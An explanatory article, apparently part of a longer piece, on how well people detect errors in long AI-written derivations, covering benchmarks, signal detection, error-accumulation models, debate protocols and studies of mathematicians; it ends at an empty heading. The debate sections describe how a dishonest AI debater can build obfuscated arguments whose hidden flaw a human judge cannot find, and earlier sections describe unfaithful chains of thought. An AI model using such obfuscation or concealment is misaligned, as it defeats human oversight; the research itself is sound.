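# How well people find errors in long step-by-step derivations written by AI

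## What it means to check a derivation

A derivation is a sequence of written steps, each of which should follow from earlier ones, ending in an answer or a theorem. A page of school algebra, an engineer's load calculation and a published proof are all derivations. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write long derivations, and the people who receive them have to judge whether every step is valid. Researchers have studied how well people do this, mostly by planting mistakes in worked solutions or by paying experts to mark AI solutions line by line. Understanding their results requires a few terms from logic, psychology and statistics.

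Readers check a derivation step by step, but where one step ends and the next begins is partly a matter of convention. Many datasets split a solution wherever the model left a blank line. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a set of 3,400 AI-written mathematics solutions in which experts marked the first error. The researchers found that models used blank lines very unevenly, so that some "steps" were fragments and others held several inferences. They had another model re-divide the text before any expert read it, and the solutions then averaged between five and nine steps.

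A chain of thought is the intermediate steps a language model writes before or alongside its answer. It often includes false starts and revisions, which can make it much longer than a polished solution. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) counted hundreds of steps, and sometimes more than a thousand, in chains that a small model wrote in its extended "thinking" mode.

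### Right answers, valid steps, faithful steps

A reader can ask three questions about an AI solution: whether the final answer is right, whether each step is valid, and whether the written steps show how the model actually reached the answer. Studies of how well people find errors address the second question, which is easy to confuse with the other two.

A derivation can reach the right answer through invalid steps. For example, cancelling the 6s in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct, but the method is invalid. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives this example and classifies the unsound ways in which models reach correct answers. In ProcessBench, a benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, experts found at least one wrong step in 3.5% of the correctly answered solutions to grade-school problems and in 51.8% of those in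 the hardest set, which has Olympiad-level problems. The solutions came from open models of 2024, so the percentages are dated, but the share rose with difficulty for every model studied.

Stronger models also reach correct answers through unsound reasoning. Mang and colleagues gave 32 questions to several leading models of 2025. GPT-5 answered 29 correctly, four of them through unsound reasoning. The smaller o4-mini answered 25 correctly, 12 of them through unsound reasoning. These rates are probably higher than users would see on ordinary problems, because the team picked questions that a weaker model had only ever answered correctly through unsound reasoning.

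If every step of a derivation is valid and nothing is missing, the answer has to be right. A wrong answer therefore proves that there is an error somewhere, but doesn't show where it is. Even experts sometimes miss it. In under 1% of cases, the ProcessBench annotators accepted every step of a solution whose answer was wrong, and ProcessBench excluded those cases.

A derivation is faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction", according to a definition by Jacovi and Goldberg quoted in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026). In a common test, researchers add a misleading hint to the question. If the model switches to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint in its chain of thought, *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes this as information passing directly from the prompt to the answer rather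 than through the written steps.

Du and colleagues restarted a model many times from each step in its chain of thought and recorded how often it ended at the same answer. In one geometry solution, the model wrote twice, in nearly the same words, that it might have made a mistake. The first remark had no effect on the final answer, but the second raised the chance of reaching that answer from about 52% to about 94%. Other language models did better than a simple baseline at identifying the influential steps from the text alone, but fell well short of what was achievable.

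None of this directly affects whether a derivation is valid. If a mathematician guesses a result and then proves it, a reader can check the proof without knowing about the guess. The source of the answer and the validity of the derivation are both in question with Miracle Steps, Mang and colleagues' term for places where a derivation jumps from confused working to the correct value without justification. When they made the model answer the same problems without working, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely outputs for 83% of the problems with Miracle Steps, compared with 63% of the problems with other kinds of unsound reasoning. The model had probably memorised some of these answers. But someone checking the derivation can reject the step without knowing that, because nothing before it supports it.

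### A false step and a missing one

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, illustrate their work with a school problem. A bathroom floor is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long; what is its area in square feet? Suppose a model writes:

1. The width is 10 × 6 = 60 inches.
2. The length is 20 × 6 = 120 inches.
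3. The area is 60 × 120 = 7,200 square inches.
4. Dividing by 12 gives 600 square feet.

Step 4 is false. A square foot is 12 inches by 12 inches, or 144 square inches, so the divisor should be 144 and the answer 50 square feet. The floor is 5 feet by 10 feet, which gives the same area. The division in step 4 is done correctly, so a reader who only redoes the arithmetic will find no error in any of the four steps.

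Now take a calculus problem: find the largest value of x³ − 3x for x between −2 and 3, both ends included.

1. The derivative, 3x² − 3, is zero at x = −1 and x = 1.
2. The function equals 2 at x = −1 and −2 at x = 1.
3. The larger value is 2, so the maximum is 2.

The first two steps are true, but a function on a closed interval can also reach its maximum at an end, where its derivative need not be zero. At x = 3 the value is 27 − 9 = 18. The conclusion is false because the derivation omits the ends of the interval. If the interval ran from −2 to 2 instead, the same three lines would still have this omission but would give the right answer, since the function equals 2 at x = 2 and −2 at x = −2.

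Researchers classify errors in different ways. Zheng and colleagues list mathematical errors (such as bad arithmetic), invalid logic, misunderstood concepts, and omissions. Zhou and colleagues use a finer scheme of nine types, in which the tile mistake would be a unit-conversion error and the calculus mistake a missing step. Such labels are often debatable. Dividing by 12 could be a slip or a misunderstanding of area, and the text isn't enough to tell which. Zheng's team judged the sorting intractable and did not ask its annotators to label error types.

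The distinction between false steps and omissions matters more than the rest of the taxonomy because the two require different kinds of reading. A reader can test a false step directly, but to catch an omission they have to know what a complete argument would contain and notice that part of it is missing. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng et al., 2025) adds that readers may assume a skipped premise was too obvious to mention, and sometimes they are right.

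Checkers also need a rule for steps that come after a mistake. Suppose the tile solution continues: "At $4 a square foot, the floor costs $2,400." The multiplication is correct, but the cost is wrong because of the earlier mistake. Zhang and Graf (2025), in *Mathematical Computation and Reasoning Errors by Large Language Models*, would mark the step "conditionally correct", since their rubric disregards earlier errors. Under the rules of *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about sound recordings, the step would count as an error because it builds on a false claim. Zheng's team avoids the problem by marking only the earliest wrong step, called the first error step. Because of these differences, counts of wrong steps from different datasets are not comparable unless the rules match. The position of the first error is easier to compare, though omissions can make it ambiguous.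 In the calculus example, step 3 is the first line that does not follow, but a reader who answers "something is missing after step 2" has found the same fault, so scorers have to decide beforehand whether to accept that answer.

### Scoring the reader

Detection means judging correctly that a derivation contains an error somewhere. Localisation means naming the step that contains it. Someone who rejects the tile solution because no ordinary bathroom covers 600 square feet has detected the error without localising it. Localisation is harder to do and harder to pass by luck. Random guessing gives the right yes-or-no judgment half the time, but it picks the faulty step out of four only a quarter of the time. To score either one, experimenters usually use planted errors, which are mistakes they insert at a known step.

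A false alarm is a report of an error in a sound derivation or step. False alarms are easy to overlook, and their effect on a score depends on the base rate of errors, which is the share of derivations in the set that contain an error. Zhou and colleagues showed each participant nine flawed solutions and one sound one. A participant who marked all ten wrong without reading them would have scored 90%, higher than the average in any of the study's four groups.

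Signal detection theory, which radar researchers developed in the early 1950s, offers a way round this. The idea is that every derivation gives the reader some impression of wrongness. Flawed ones tend to give a stronger impression than sound ones, but the two ranges overlap, and the reader reports an error when the impression passes some threshold. Two things then shape the answers: how far apart the ranges lie, and where the reader has put the threshold. The measure d′ (read "d-prime") isolates the distance:

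d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of flawed derivations that the reader flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound ones that the reader flags. The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations, so that 50% becomes 0 and about 84% becomes 1. A reader who flags flawed and sound derivations equally often has a d′ of zero, no matter how many flawed ones they flag.

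Anderson (2015), in *Teaching signal detection theory with pseudoscience*, uses an invented example in which a spiritualist and a sceptic listen for voices in radio noise. Their rates could equally describe two people checking derivations. The last three rows of the table show the overall accuracy each would reach at different base rates.

| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 92% | 58% |
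| False-alarm rate | 48% | 9% |
| d′ | 1.46 | 1.54 |
| Accuracy if 90% of items are flawed | 88.0% | 61.3% |
| Accuracy if 50% are flawed | 72.0% | 74.5% |
| Accuracy if 10% are flawed | 56.0% | 87.7% |

The readers are almost equally good at telling flawed derivations from sound ones, but Reader A is more willing to flag an error. This makes A appear skilled on a set of mostly flawed derivations and incompetent when errors are rare. If 10 out of 100 derivations were flawed, A would flag about 52, and only 9 of those would contain an error.

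In its simple form, d′ assumes that readers' impressions of flawed items vary as much as their impressions of sound ones. *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning* (Trippas, Handley and Verde, 2014) describes a version that drops this assumption but requires asking readers how confident they are in each judgment. Estimating d′ for each participant also requires enough sound items. A participant who sees only one has a false-alarm rate of either 0% or 100%, so researchers can then estimate d′ only for whole groups. ProcessBench uses a cruder measure for the same purpose, the harmonic mean of a judge's accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on sound ones, which is zero for a judge who calls everything wrong.

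### When two judges agree

Calculating any of these scores requires knowing which steps are wrong. Experimenters know this if they planted the errors, but for errors a model made by itself, they rely on the opinion of expert judges. They usually check that opinion by seeing whether the judges agree with each other.

Raw agreement overstates how consistent two raters are, since two people who answer at random will still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing by the largest value that difference could have taken. A kappa of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means agreement at chance level. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which two obstetricians sort 20 fetal heart traces into normal and abnormal. They agree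 on 17, or 85%. One calls 30% of the traces abnormal and the other 45%, so by chance they would both say "abnormal" 0.30 × 0.45 = 13.5% of the time and both say "normal" 0.70 × 0.55 = 38.5% of the time, for a total of 52%. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.69.

Correcting for chance agreement between judges matters most when one verdict is rare, as "wrong" often is for single steps. Suppose two judges each flag 5 steps out of 100 as wrong and never flag the same step. They agree on 90 steps, but their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is slightly below zero.

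A high kappa can still be misleading. Zhang and Graf report a kappa of 0.737 between an expert and OpenAI's o1 model on 70 solution steps, and 0.366 between the expert and the weaker GPT-4o. But the expert was verifying labels that the models had already assigned, which probably raised the agreement. Kappa also measures only agreement, so two judges who both forget about endpoints in the calculus example will agree perfectly even though both are wrong.

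### Why a wrong step can read well

Fluency is psychologists' term for how easily a person takes something in. Step 4 of the tile solution is fluent because its notation is correct, it relies on a true equation, and the number 12 is familiar from converting between feet and inches.

Ease of reading does not in itself seem to stop people from finding errors. When Trippas, Handley and Verde gave 76 students short logical arguments, the half who read them in a faint italic script were worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones. But in AI-written derivations, a bad step can be as easy to read as a good one, so readers can't use ease of reading to judge whether a step is correct.

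Confident wording can also make readers report fewer errors. Park and colleagues planted errors in some AI explanations of moral judgments, left others sound, and randomly gave each a hedged, neutral or confident tone. Readers reported an error in 50.4% of the explanations with hedges such as "might" and 40.5% of those with phrases such as "it is evident that". The study did not test mathematics, and its figures pool sound and flawed explanations, so they show more about how readily people object than about how well they tell the two apart.

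An expected conclusion has a similar effect. Many people accept the argument "flowers have petals, roses have petals, so roses are flowers" as valid, although the conclusion does not follow. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) cites an experiment by Evans and colleagues in which people accepted invalid arguments 92% of the time when the conclusion was believable and 8% of the time when it was not. The 2018 team reanalysed 22 studies with 993 participants and found that belief mainly changes how readily people say "valid". It does not in general change how well they tell valid arguments from invalid ones, as the standard view had long held, though the effect varies with a person's reasoning ability. The wrong answers in the two worked examples differ in how believable they are. A 600-square-foot bathroom is odd enough to send a reader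 back to the working, while a maximum of 2 looks like an ordinary textbook answer.

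## Why length makes checking harder: models of the task

A long derivation is harder to check than a short one, even if each step is equally easy to follow. Every extra step is another chance for the writer to make an error and for the reader to miss it. A simple probability model shows how quickly these chances add up.

Suppose a derivation has n steps and the writer gets each one wrong with probability e, independently of the rest. The chance that all the steps are right is (1 − e)^n. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) derives this law for language models, assuming that the answer is right only if every step is. With e = 0.01, the chance is 95% for 5 steps and 37% for 100. According to *Epistemic Phase Transitions in Mathematical Proofs* (2020), if one step in a thousand goes wrong, a proof of more than 700 steps is more likely than not to have failed.

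Now add a reader who catches a wrong step with probability d and never objects to a right one. Each step is either right (probability 1 − e), wrong and caught (ed), or wrong and missed (e(1 − d)). A reading that finds nothing rules out the middle case, so the chance that any given step is right rises to (1 − e)/(1 − ed). For the whole derivation:

P(sound, given that the reader found nothing) = ((1 − e)/(1 − ed))^n

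The table uses e = 0.01. In the last column, two readers work independently, so together they catch 1 − 0.3² = 91% of wrong steps.

| Steps | Before reading | One reader, d = 0.4 | One reader, d = 0.7 | Two readers, d = 0.7 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 97% | 98.5% | 99.5% |
| 20 | 82% | 89% | 94% | 98% |
| 100 | 37% | 55% | 74% | 91% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 5% | 22% | 63% |

Out of 1,000 derivations of 100 steps each, about 366 are sound and 634 contain at least one error. A reader with d = 0.7 flags 505 of the flawed ones and passes the other 495 derivations. Of those 495, 366 are sound, which gives the 74%, and 129 are flawed. The reader catches 80% of the flawed derivations, compared with 70% when derivations are 5 steps long, because a long flawed derivation often contains several errors and catching one is enough. So as derivations get longer, a reader can catch a larger share of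 the flawed ones, even though a derivation that passes is less likely to be sound. Experiments that plant exactly one error in each derivation remove this rise in the detection rate.

When e is small, the formula is close to exp(−ne(1 − d)), where ne(1 − d) is the average number of errors the reader misses. In 100 steps, the writer makes one error on average, and the reader misses an average of 0.3 errors. If the derivation doubles in length, the reader has to halve the share of errors missed to keep the same confidence. Reaching 95% confidence in a 100-step derivation takes a d of about 0.95. The formula holds d constant, but attention may fade during a long reading. If d were 0.7 for the first 50 steps and 0.4 for the last 50, confidence in a 100-step derivation would drop from 74% to 64%.

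Real readers also raise false alarms. If a reader wrongly objects to 1% of sound steps, only 37% of sound 100-step derivations get through without an objection. A second reader with the same false-alarm rate cuts this to 13%. The extra confidence in the last column of the table therefore requires more work, because someone has to recheck every flagged step, and most long, sound derivations will have at least one.

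### Where independence fails

The writer's errors are not fully independent. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports that models lost track of a problem's state on 3.1% of steps that followed a correct step and 8.9% of steps that followed an error. Clustering leaves more derivations free of errors, because the same number of errors falls on fewer of them, but the effect here is small. If those two rates held throughout, about 4.3% of 100-step derivations would be flawless, compared with 3.5% if the same number of errors fell at random.

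Differences between problems matter more. Suppose a model makes one error per 1,000 steps on half of its problems and 19 per 1,000 on the other half. The average error rate is still 1% per step, but 53% of 100-step derivations are sound, compared with 37% if every problem had the same rate. If a checker with d = 0.7 finds no errors, the chance that the derivation is sound rises to 88%, partly because the problem is then more likely to be one of the easy ones.

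AI systems can also do much better on long tasks than multiplying their success rates on each step would suggest. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on chains of up to 20 dependent tasks that involve calling other software. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the tasks when it did them singly, which implies a success rate of about 35% on the full chain, but its actual rate was 72.7%. Some of the gap arises because a chain could pass without every intermediate result being right, and some probably reflects genuine competence. An agent can often recover from a slip in software tasks like these. A derivation with a wrong step remains flawed, though a model may notice and fix the mistake before presenting the result. The table is therefore a better guide to how confidence falls with length than to how many AI derivations are sound.

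Readers' mistakes are also correlated, which is the more serious problem for anyone relying on a second opinion. The 91% figure for two readers holds only if the second is as likely to catch an error the first missed as any other error. Suppose instead that 20% of wrong steps involve something neither reader knows, and that each reader catches 87.5% of the rest. Each still catches 70% overall, but together they catch only 79%, and confidence in a 100-step derivation rises to 81%. Adding more readers with the same gap in knowledge could not raise it above 82%.

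*The Existential Risk of Math Errors* quotes an example from the development of the atomic bomb. A man was asked to check a calculation of the probability that the test bomb would ignite the atmosphere. The next day he reported that the arithmetic was apparently correct but that he did not know about the formulas. A second person checking the arithmetic would have added very little, because the formulas would still have been unchecked.

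Readers of AI work may also share a mistaken expectation about where errors occur. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that incorrect AI proofs often fail at trivial steps. In one case GPT-5.2 wrote an invalid step, rejected the same step when the researchers later asked about it separately, and gave it the lowest difficulty rating on a five-point scale. The researchers argue that competent human provers do not make such elementary mistakes. It makes sense to skim the routine lines of a human's proof and concentrate on the hard ones, but if two readers both do this with an AI-written proof, they are likely to miss the same errors.

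### When checking is worth the effort

The model so far assumes that someone reads every step. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they stand to gain. On this account, overreliance (accepting a wrong AI output) is often a strategic choice rather than an inevitable result of human psychology.

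If a derivation has probability b of containing an error, a reader has probability d of catching it, catching it saves an amount V, and reading costs c per step, then reading all n steps is worthwhile roughly when b × d × V is greater than c × n. With b at 10%, d at 0.7, V at $100 and c at 50 cents, checking is worthwhile up to about 14 steps. For a bridge design, where an error might cost $1 million, the limit would be 140,000 steps. If the AI improves until only 1% of its derivations contain an error, the $100 problem is no longer worth checking at even two steps. People who decide this way will check less as the AI gets better, and they will stop checking the longest derivations first.

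Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account on 731 online participants, who had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's proposed path highlighted on the maze, and when the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. The highlighted path made no clear difference to overreliance in small and medium mazes but reduced it in the largest, 50-by-50 mazes, where following the path saved the most work compared with solving the maze unaided.

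Other participants saw the same path as a written list of moves, such as "left, up, right". They accepted wrong answers more often than people who saw the highlights, and about as often as people who saw no explanation. In a follow-up with 15 participants, the team turned the path blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent.

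The written list is the condition most like a derivation, because the reader has to check one by one whether the moves are allowed. It contained everything needed to catch the AI's mistakes, but that didn't help people who found it too laborious to use. Anyone can see that a line in a maze crosses a wall, but recognising an invalid inference in mathematics may require training that higher pay can't replace, even though it can make people try harder.

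*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues more generally that an explanation improves people's decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. Many explanations, such as those that highlight the words that most influenced a judgment, can accurately describe the AI's workings without showing whether its answer is right.

Fok and Weld compiled 29 results from earlier experiments and asked when a person and an AI together did better than either alone. This happened in all five cases where they judged that the explanation allowed verification. It also happened in three of the other 24, but in those three the team did better than either alone even when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The pattern fits their theory but doesn't test it independently, because they classified the explanations themselves and the results were already published.

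A derivation ought to do well by this standard. Fok and Weld compare the highlighted path to what computer scientists call a certificate, extra information that makes a hard-to-find answer easy to confirm. A reader can likewise confirm a derivation without having been able to find it, but the work grows with the derivation's length, as it does with the path's. Checking can also only confirm an answer, not refute it, because an invalid derivation may still have a correct answer, just as a legal path may exist when the highlighted one is illegal.

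Fok and Weld also imagine a maze with three exits, where the task is to find the nearest one. They predict that showing the route to one exit would not help much, since the reader would still have to find the other two routes to compare them, but that showing all three would help. A derivation that omits cases creates the same difficulty, since the reader has to reconstruct them.

### A flaw that nobody can find

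If reading a whole derivation takes too much effort, somebody else can point to the suspicious step. Debate, a proposal for supervising AI systems on questions that people can't easily judge, is based on this idea. Two AI systems argue for different answers. Each breaks its argument into smaller claims, the opponent attacks one, and they repeat this until the dispute comes down to a claim simple enough for a human judge to decide. The judge never has to read the whole argument, provided that the honest side can find the flaw in the dishonest side's argument.

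Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, tested this with people in all the roles, using physics questions about things like icebergs and a ball on a string. Their first judges, recruited online, were often inattentive. The team then accepted only people who answered all five questions correctly on a test of attention and critical reasoning. Judges also had to get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the debates would still be hard for them. The team also changed the rules to stop debaters from dodging questions or exploiting ambiguous words.

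Even after all of these changes, a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong but in which neither could find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and they believed that a debater could build such an argument for every physics question they had studied. The honest debater could only reply that there was an error somewhere and that any particular step had a small chance of containing it.

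Even when it is easy to show that an argument contains an error, finding the error can be practically impossible. Suppose someone claims that a very large number is prime when it is in fact the product of two large primes. Their argument divides the possible factors into a million ranges and asserts, for each range, that it contains no factor. Nearly all of these assertions are true. The Miller–Rabin test can quickly show that the number is not prime, so both debaters know that at least one assertion is false. But the test doesn't reveal the factors, and finding the false assertion means finding a factor, for which there is no known efficient method.

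Barnes and Christiano did not think that this trick would fool a judge, since the argument looks so different from an honest one. They also give a general method for defending a false claim F. The debater picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these assertions is false. If A is true, the second is false, and if A is false, the first is false. The debater can then split each assertion in the same way, using a new uncertain statement each time. After two rounds there are four assertions, one of them false, and after ten rounds there are 1,024. A judge who examines one at random will find it true 99.9% of the time.

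An honest argument can look much the same. Barnes and Christiano wrote out two honest examples, which already had about 30 claims with less than half of the argument expanded. Where the two sides' final claims could be compared, the largest difference was 96% against nearly 100%. Judges often had to be at least 99% confident of a claim to side with the honest debater.

Barnes and Christiano describe what they saw but don't report how often judges were fooled. A commenter who asked whether other experts could find the flaws was told that nobody had tried this systematically. Their debaters were also trying to hide the error, which an ordinary chatbot writing a derivation presumably is not. Later experiments have done little to settle the matter. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *FindTheFlaws* that most studies of such methods record whether judges reached the right verdict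 and pay far less attention to whether they found the mistake.

### A reply: estimate instead of search

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes rules under which the critic no longer has to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, divides its argument into subclaims. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each subclaim is true. The prover must then pick a subclaim whose estimate it considers wrong and state whether the estimate is too high or too low. That subclaim becomes the new topic, and the process repeats until a human judge decides the last claim. The prover earns points for correctly predicting the estimator's errors.

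Suppose the prover offers 100 subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 1% chance of being false. The prover then picks one, which is almost certainly true, so the estimate is off by only one percentage point and the prover scores close to zero. The prover can't exploit the flaw because it doesn't know where the flaw is either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, on average, an estimator can keep a dishonest prover's score low in this way without using vastly more computation than the prover does.

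An honest prover can win only if it knows the correct answer to every subclaim it relies on and its argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. The claim that most studies support the drug has a ρ of 4 however many studies there are, because it takes many faulty studies to overturn the majority.

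But if a derivation needs all of its q steps, an error in any one of them invalidates it, so ρ equals q. The number of debates needed to get a useful signal grows with ρ, and when ρ is as large as the number of subclaims, the method has no advantage over examining randomly chosen subclaims. In the discussion below Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a shorter account of the work, Barnes similarly objected that the first version excluded any proof that requires all its steps to be correct. Barnes also did not think that the protocol solved the examples in the 2020 post. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest treating mathematics separately, by requiring formal proofs that a computer can check and saving debate for less exact claims.

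The other way to make an argument stable is to support each claim with several independent pieces of evidence, but a judge may be unable to tell whether they are independent. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a forum note, calculates how much correlated errors weaken the evidence. If the errors in any two pieces have a correlation of just 0.01, no amount of evidence is worth more than 100 independent pieces. The same formula applies to a panel of readers. If their errors have a correlation of 0.2, a panel of any size is worth at most five independent readers.

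Putting the rules into practice has also proved difficult. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play the two roles, and the models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information. The theory also needed correction, because the first version of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by a faulty definition of stability. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed it.

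### Checks that don't grow with the derivation

A derivation takes longer to read when it has more steps, but the answer to a 100-step derivation may be no longer than the answer to a 5-step one. Readers can often test the answer directly.

If a long calculation concludes that x = 2 solves x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6 = 0, substituting 2 into the equation gives 8 − 24 + 22 − 6 = 0. This proves that 2 is a solution, regardless of how the solver found it. It doesn't show that 2 is the only solution, and 1 and 3 also work.

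**Special cases.** A general formula has to hold in the simplest cases. The sum of the first n square numbers is n(n + 1)(2n + 1)/6. If a derivation ended with a 3 instead of the 6, trying n = 1 would give 2, but the sum is 1. Checking a few cases usually can't prove a formula right, but it can if the reader knows that the sum must be a cubic polynomial in n. A cubic formula that gives the right sum at any four values of n is then correct. Special cases can also expose an omission that the reader hasn't noticed. In the earlier calculus problem, trying x = 3 gives 18, which rules out a maximum of 2 even if the reader has forgotten to check the endpoints.

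Checking units can expose a faulty step even when its arithmetic is right. In the bathroom problem, the faulty step divides 7,200 square inches by 12 inches per foot, which gives inch-feet instead of the unit the problem asks for. A unit check can't catch a wrong pure number, such as a missing factor of 2.

Solving the problem by a different method can give more assurance than a careful reading. The 100-step derivation has a 37% chance of being sound before anyone reads it. Assume for simplicity that any error makes the answer wrong. Suppose a second method gives the right answer only half the time, and would match a wrong answer 5% of the time. If the two answers agree, the chance that the answer is right rises to 85%, compared with 74% after a reading at d = 0.7 that finds no errors.

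*Noisy Deductive Reasoning* (2020) argues more generally that each further line of proof makes a claim more probable, as long as mathematicians would be more likely to accept that line if the claim were true. *Epistemic Phase Transitions in Mathematical Proofs* applies a related idea within a single proof. Confidence decays along any one chain of steps, but the claims in a real proof often support each other by many routes, and the number of routes can grow fast enough to compensate. This may be why mathematicians trust long proofs that would probably be wrong according to the simple formula. In *Justification and the Growth of Error*, Roush (2013) raises the related puzzle of how checking a proof could ever make anyone more reliable if every added step increased the risk of error, since checking also adds steps. In the model above, checking helps because its steps can reveal an existing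 error and the conclusion does not depend on them.

Deriving a result by a second route doesn't expose a mistake that both routes share. Asking the same model the same question again is therefore a weak check, since it may misread the problem the same way twice.

A failed check of this kind doesn't locate the error, but in a chain of equations the reader can often find it without going through every line. The reader puts a number into the first and last lines and, if the values differ, tries the middle line to see which half contains the change. Repeating this narrows 100 steps to one in about seven trials. The method depends on each half being easy to test, and an obfuscated argument prevents that. It also needs lines that have a value to compute. A proof that some object exists, or that a property holds for every number, may have no such lines, and testing the theorem on examples can't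 show that the proof is valid.

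## How well mathematicians, students and referees check human-written work

Researchers in mathematics education studied how people check arguments written by others long before AI systems wrote derivations. Their experiments are small and the arguments short, but they give a baseline for how well readers find errors when they know they are supposed to be checking. Medical journals have tested their referees with planted errors, and in 2026 mathematicians began using AI to look for mistakes in human-written papers.

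### The same short proofs, read by students and mathematicians

Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, interviewed eight American undergraduates who were taking their first course on writing proofs. Each student judged four arguments for the theorem that if n is a positive integer and n² is divisible by 3, then n is divisible by 3. Earlier students had written all four for a take-home test, so the mistakes arose naturally.

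- Argument (a) confuses "odd or even" with "multiple of 3 or not" and uses the letter n for two different numbers.
- Argument (b) is sound. It shows that if n has the form 3k + 1 or 3k + 2, then n² leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3.
- Argument (c) writes n × n = 3x and concludes at once that 3 divides n. This is an omission, because the only step that needs a reason doesn't have one.
- Argument (d) supposes that n² is a multiple of 3 and then sets n = 3m, which is what it was meant to prove. At best it proves the converse.

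Two later studies reused these arguments with mathematicians. Weber (2008), in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, interviewed eight research-active mathematicians. Weber also gave them harder arguments from number theory, including a supposed proof, with a planted error, that there are infinitely many primes of the form 4k + 1. The faulty line states that every number leaving a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that does the same. This is false for 9, whose only prime factor is 3. Inglis and Alcock (2012), in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, showed the four student arguments, Weber's argument with the planted error and a calculus argument to 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year undergraduates at a British university.

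The table shows how many readers rejected each argument. Selden and Selden's students could answer "unsure" on the first reading, and the table doesn't count that as a rejection.

| Argument | Students, first reading (Selden and Selden) | Same students, after prompting | Students (Inglis and Alcock) | Mathematicians (Weber) | Mathematicians (Inglis and Alcock) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Confused cases | 4 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 9 of 18 | 8 of 8 | 12 of 12 |
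| (b) Sound | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 7 of 18 | 1 of 8 | 5 of 12 |
| (c) Missing reason | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 14 of 18 | 5 of 8 | 7 of 12 |
| (d) Proves the converse | 2 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 7 of 18 | 8 of 8 | 12 of 12 |
| Planted false line | – | – | 10 of 18 | 8 of 8 | 12 of 12 |

On the first reading, Selden and Selden's students gave 15 correct verdicts out of 32, just under half. The researchers describe this as no better than chance, which is a little harsh because only eight answers were wrong and the other nine were "unsure". The students accepted the sound argument 5 times out of 8, but rejected the flawed ones only 10 times out of 24.

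The students then reread the arguments while the interviewer, who also taught their course, asked questions. By the end they had rejected flawed arguments 18 times out of 24, and 81% of all their verdicts were correct. The interviewer never told them which arguments were valid, but a question such as "Where did that m come from anyhow?" directs attention to the faulty line of argument (d). The students therefore reached 81% with help from a knowledgeable person. Someone reading a chatbot's derivation alone is in a situation closer to the students' first reading.

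The students mostly noticed local slips. Five of them objected to notation such as n² = 9n² in argument (a), but only two recognised that argument (d) proved the converse. Those two had proved the theorem themselves earlier in the interview. One student eventually accepted argument (d) and said it was the easiest of the four to understand. Another spent 15 minutes on argument (a) before wrongly accepting it. The students said they checked every step carefully when reading proofs, so their own accounts were a poor guide to how well they did. These clumsy arguments also contained plenty of bad notation, a warning sign that is rare in AI-written derivations.

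Inglis and Alcock's undergraduates rejected the three arguments with clear mistakes, (a), (d) and the planted one, in 26 of 54 judgments, and the sound argument in 7 of 18. Pooled across students, d′ is about 0.2, so they could barely tell flawed arguments from sound ones.

The mathematicians in the two studies made 60 judgments in total on the same three flawed arguments, and rejected the argument every time. This is strong evidence that experts can find a plain mistake in a text of under ten lines when asked to look for it. But the task was too easy to show how detection would change if the mistake were subtler or the derivation ran to 200 steps.

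The mathematicians did worse on the sound argument. Six of the 20 rejected it, a false-alarm rate of 30%. At least some objected to the writing. The one mathematician in Weber's study who rejected the argument disliked its awkward opening lines, and one in Inglis and Alcock's complained that the author had most of the ingredients but hadn't put them in the right order. Neatly written AI derivations might attract fewer false alarms of this kind.

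### What experts do between the lines

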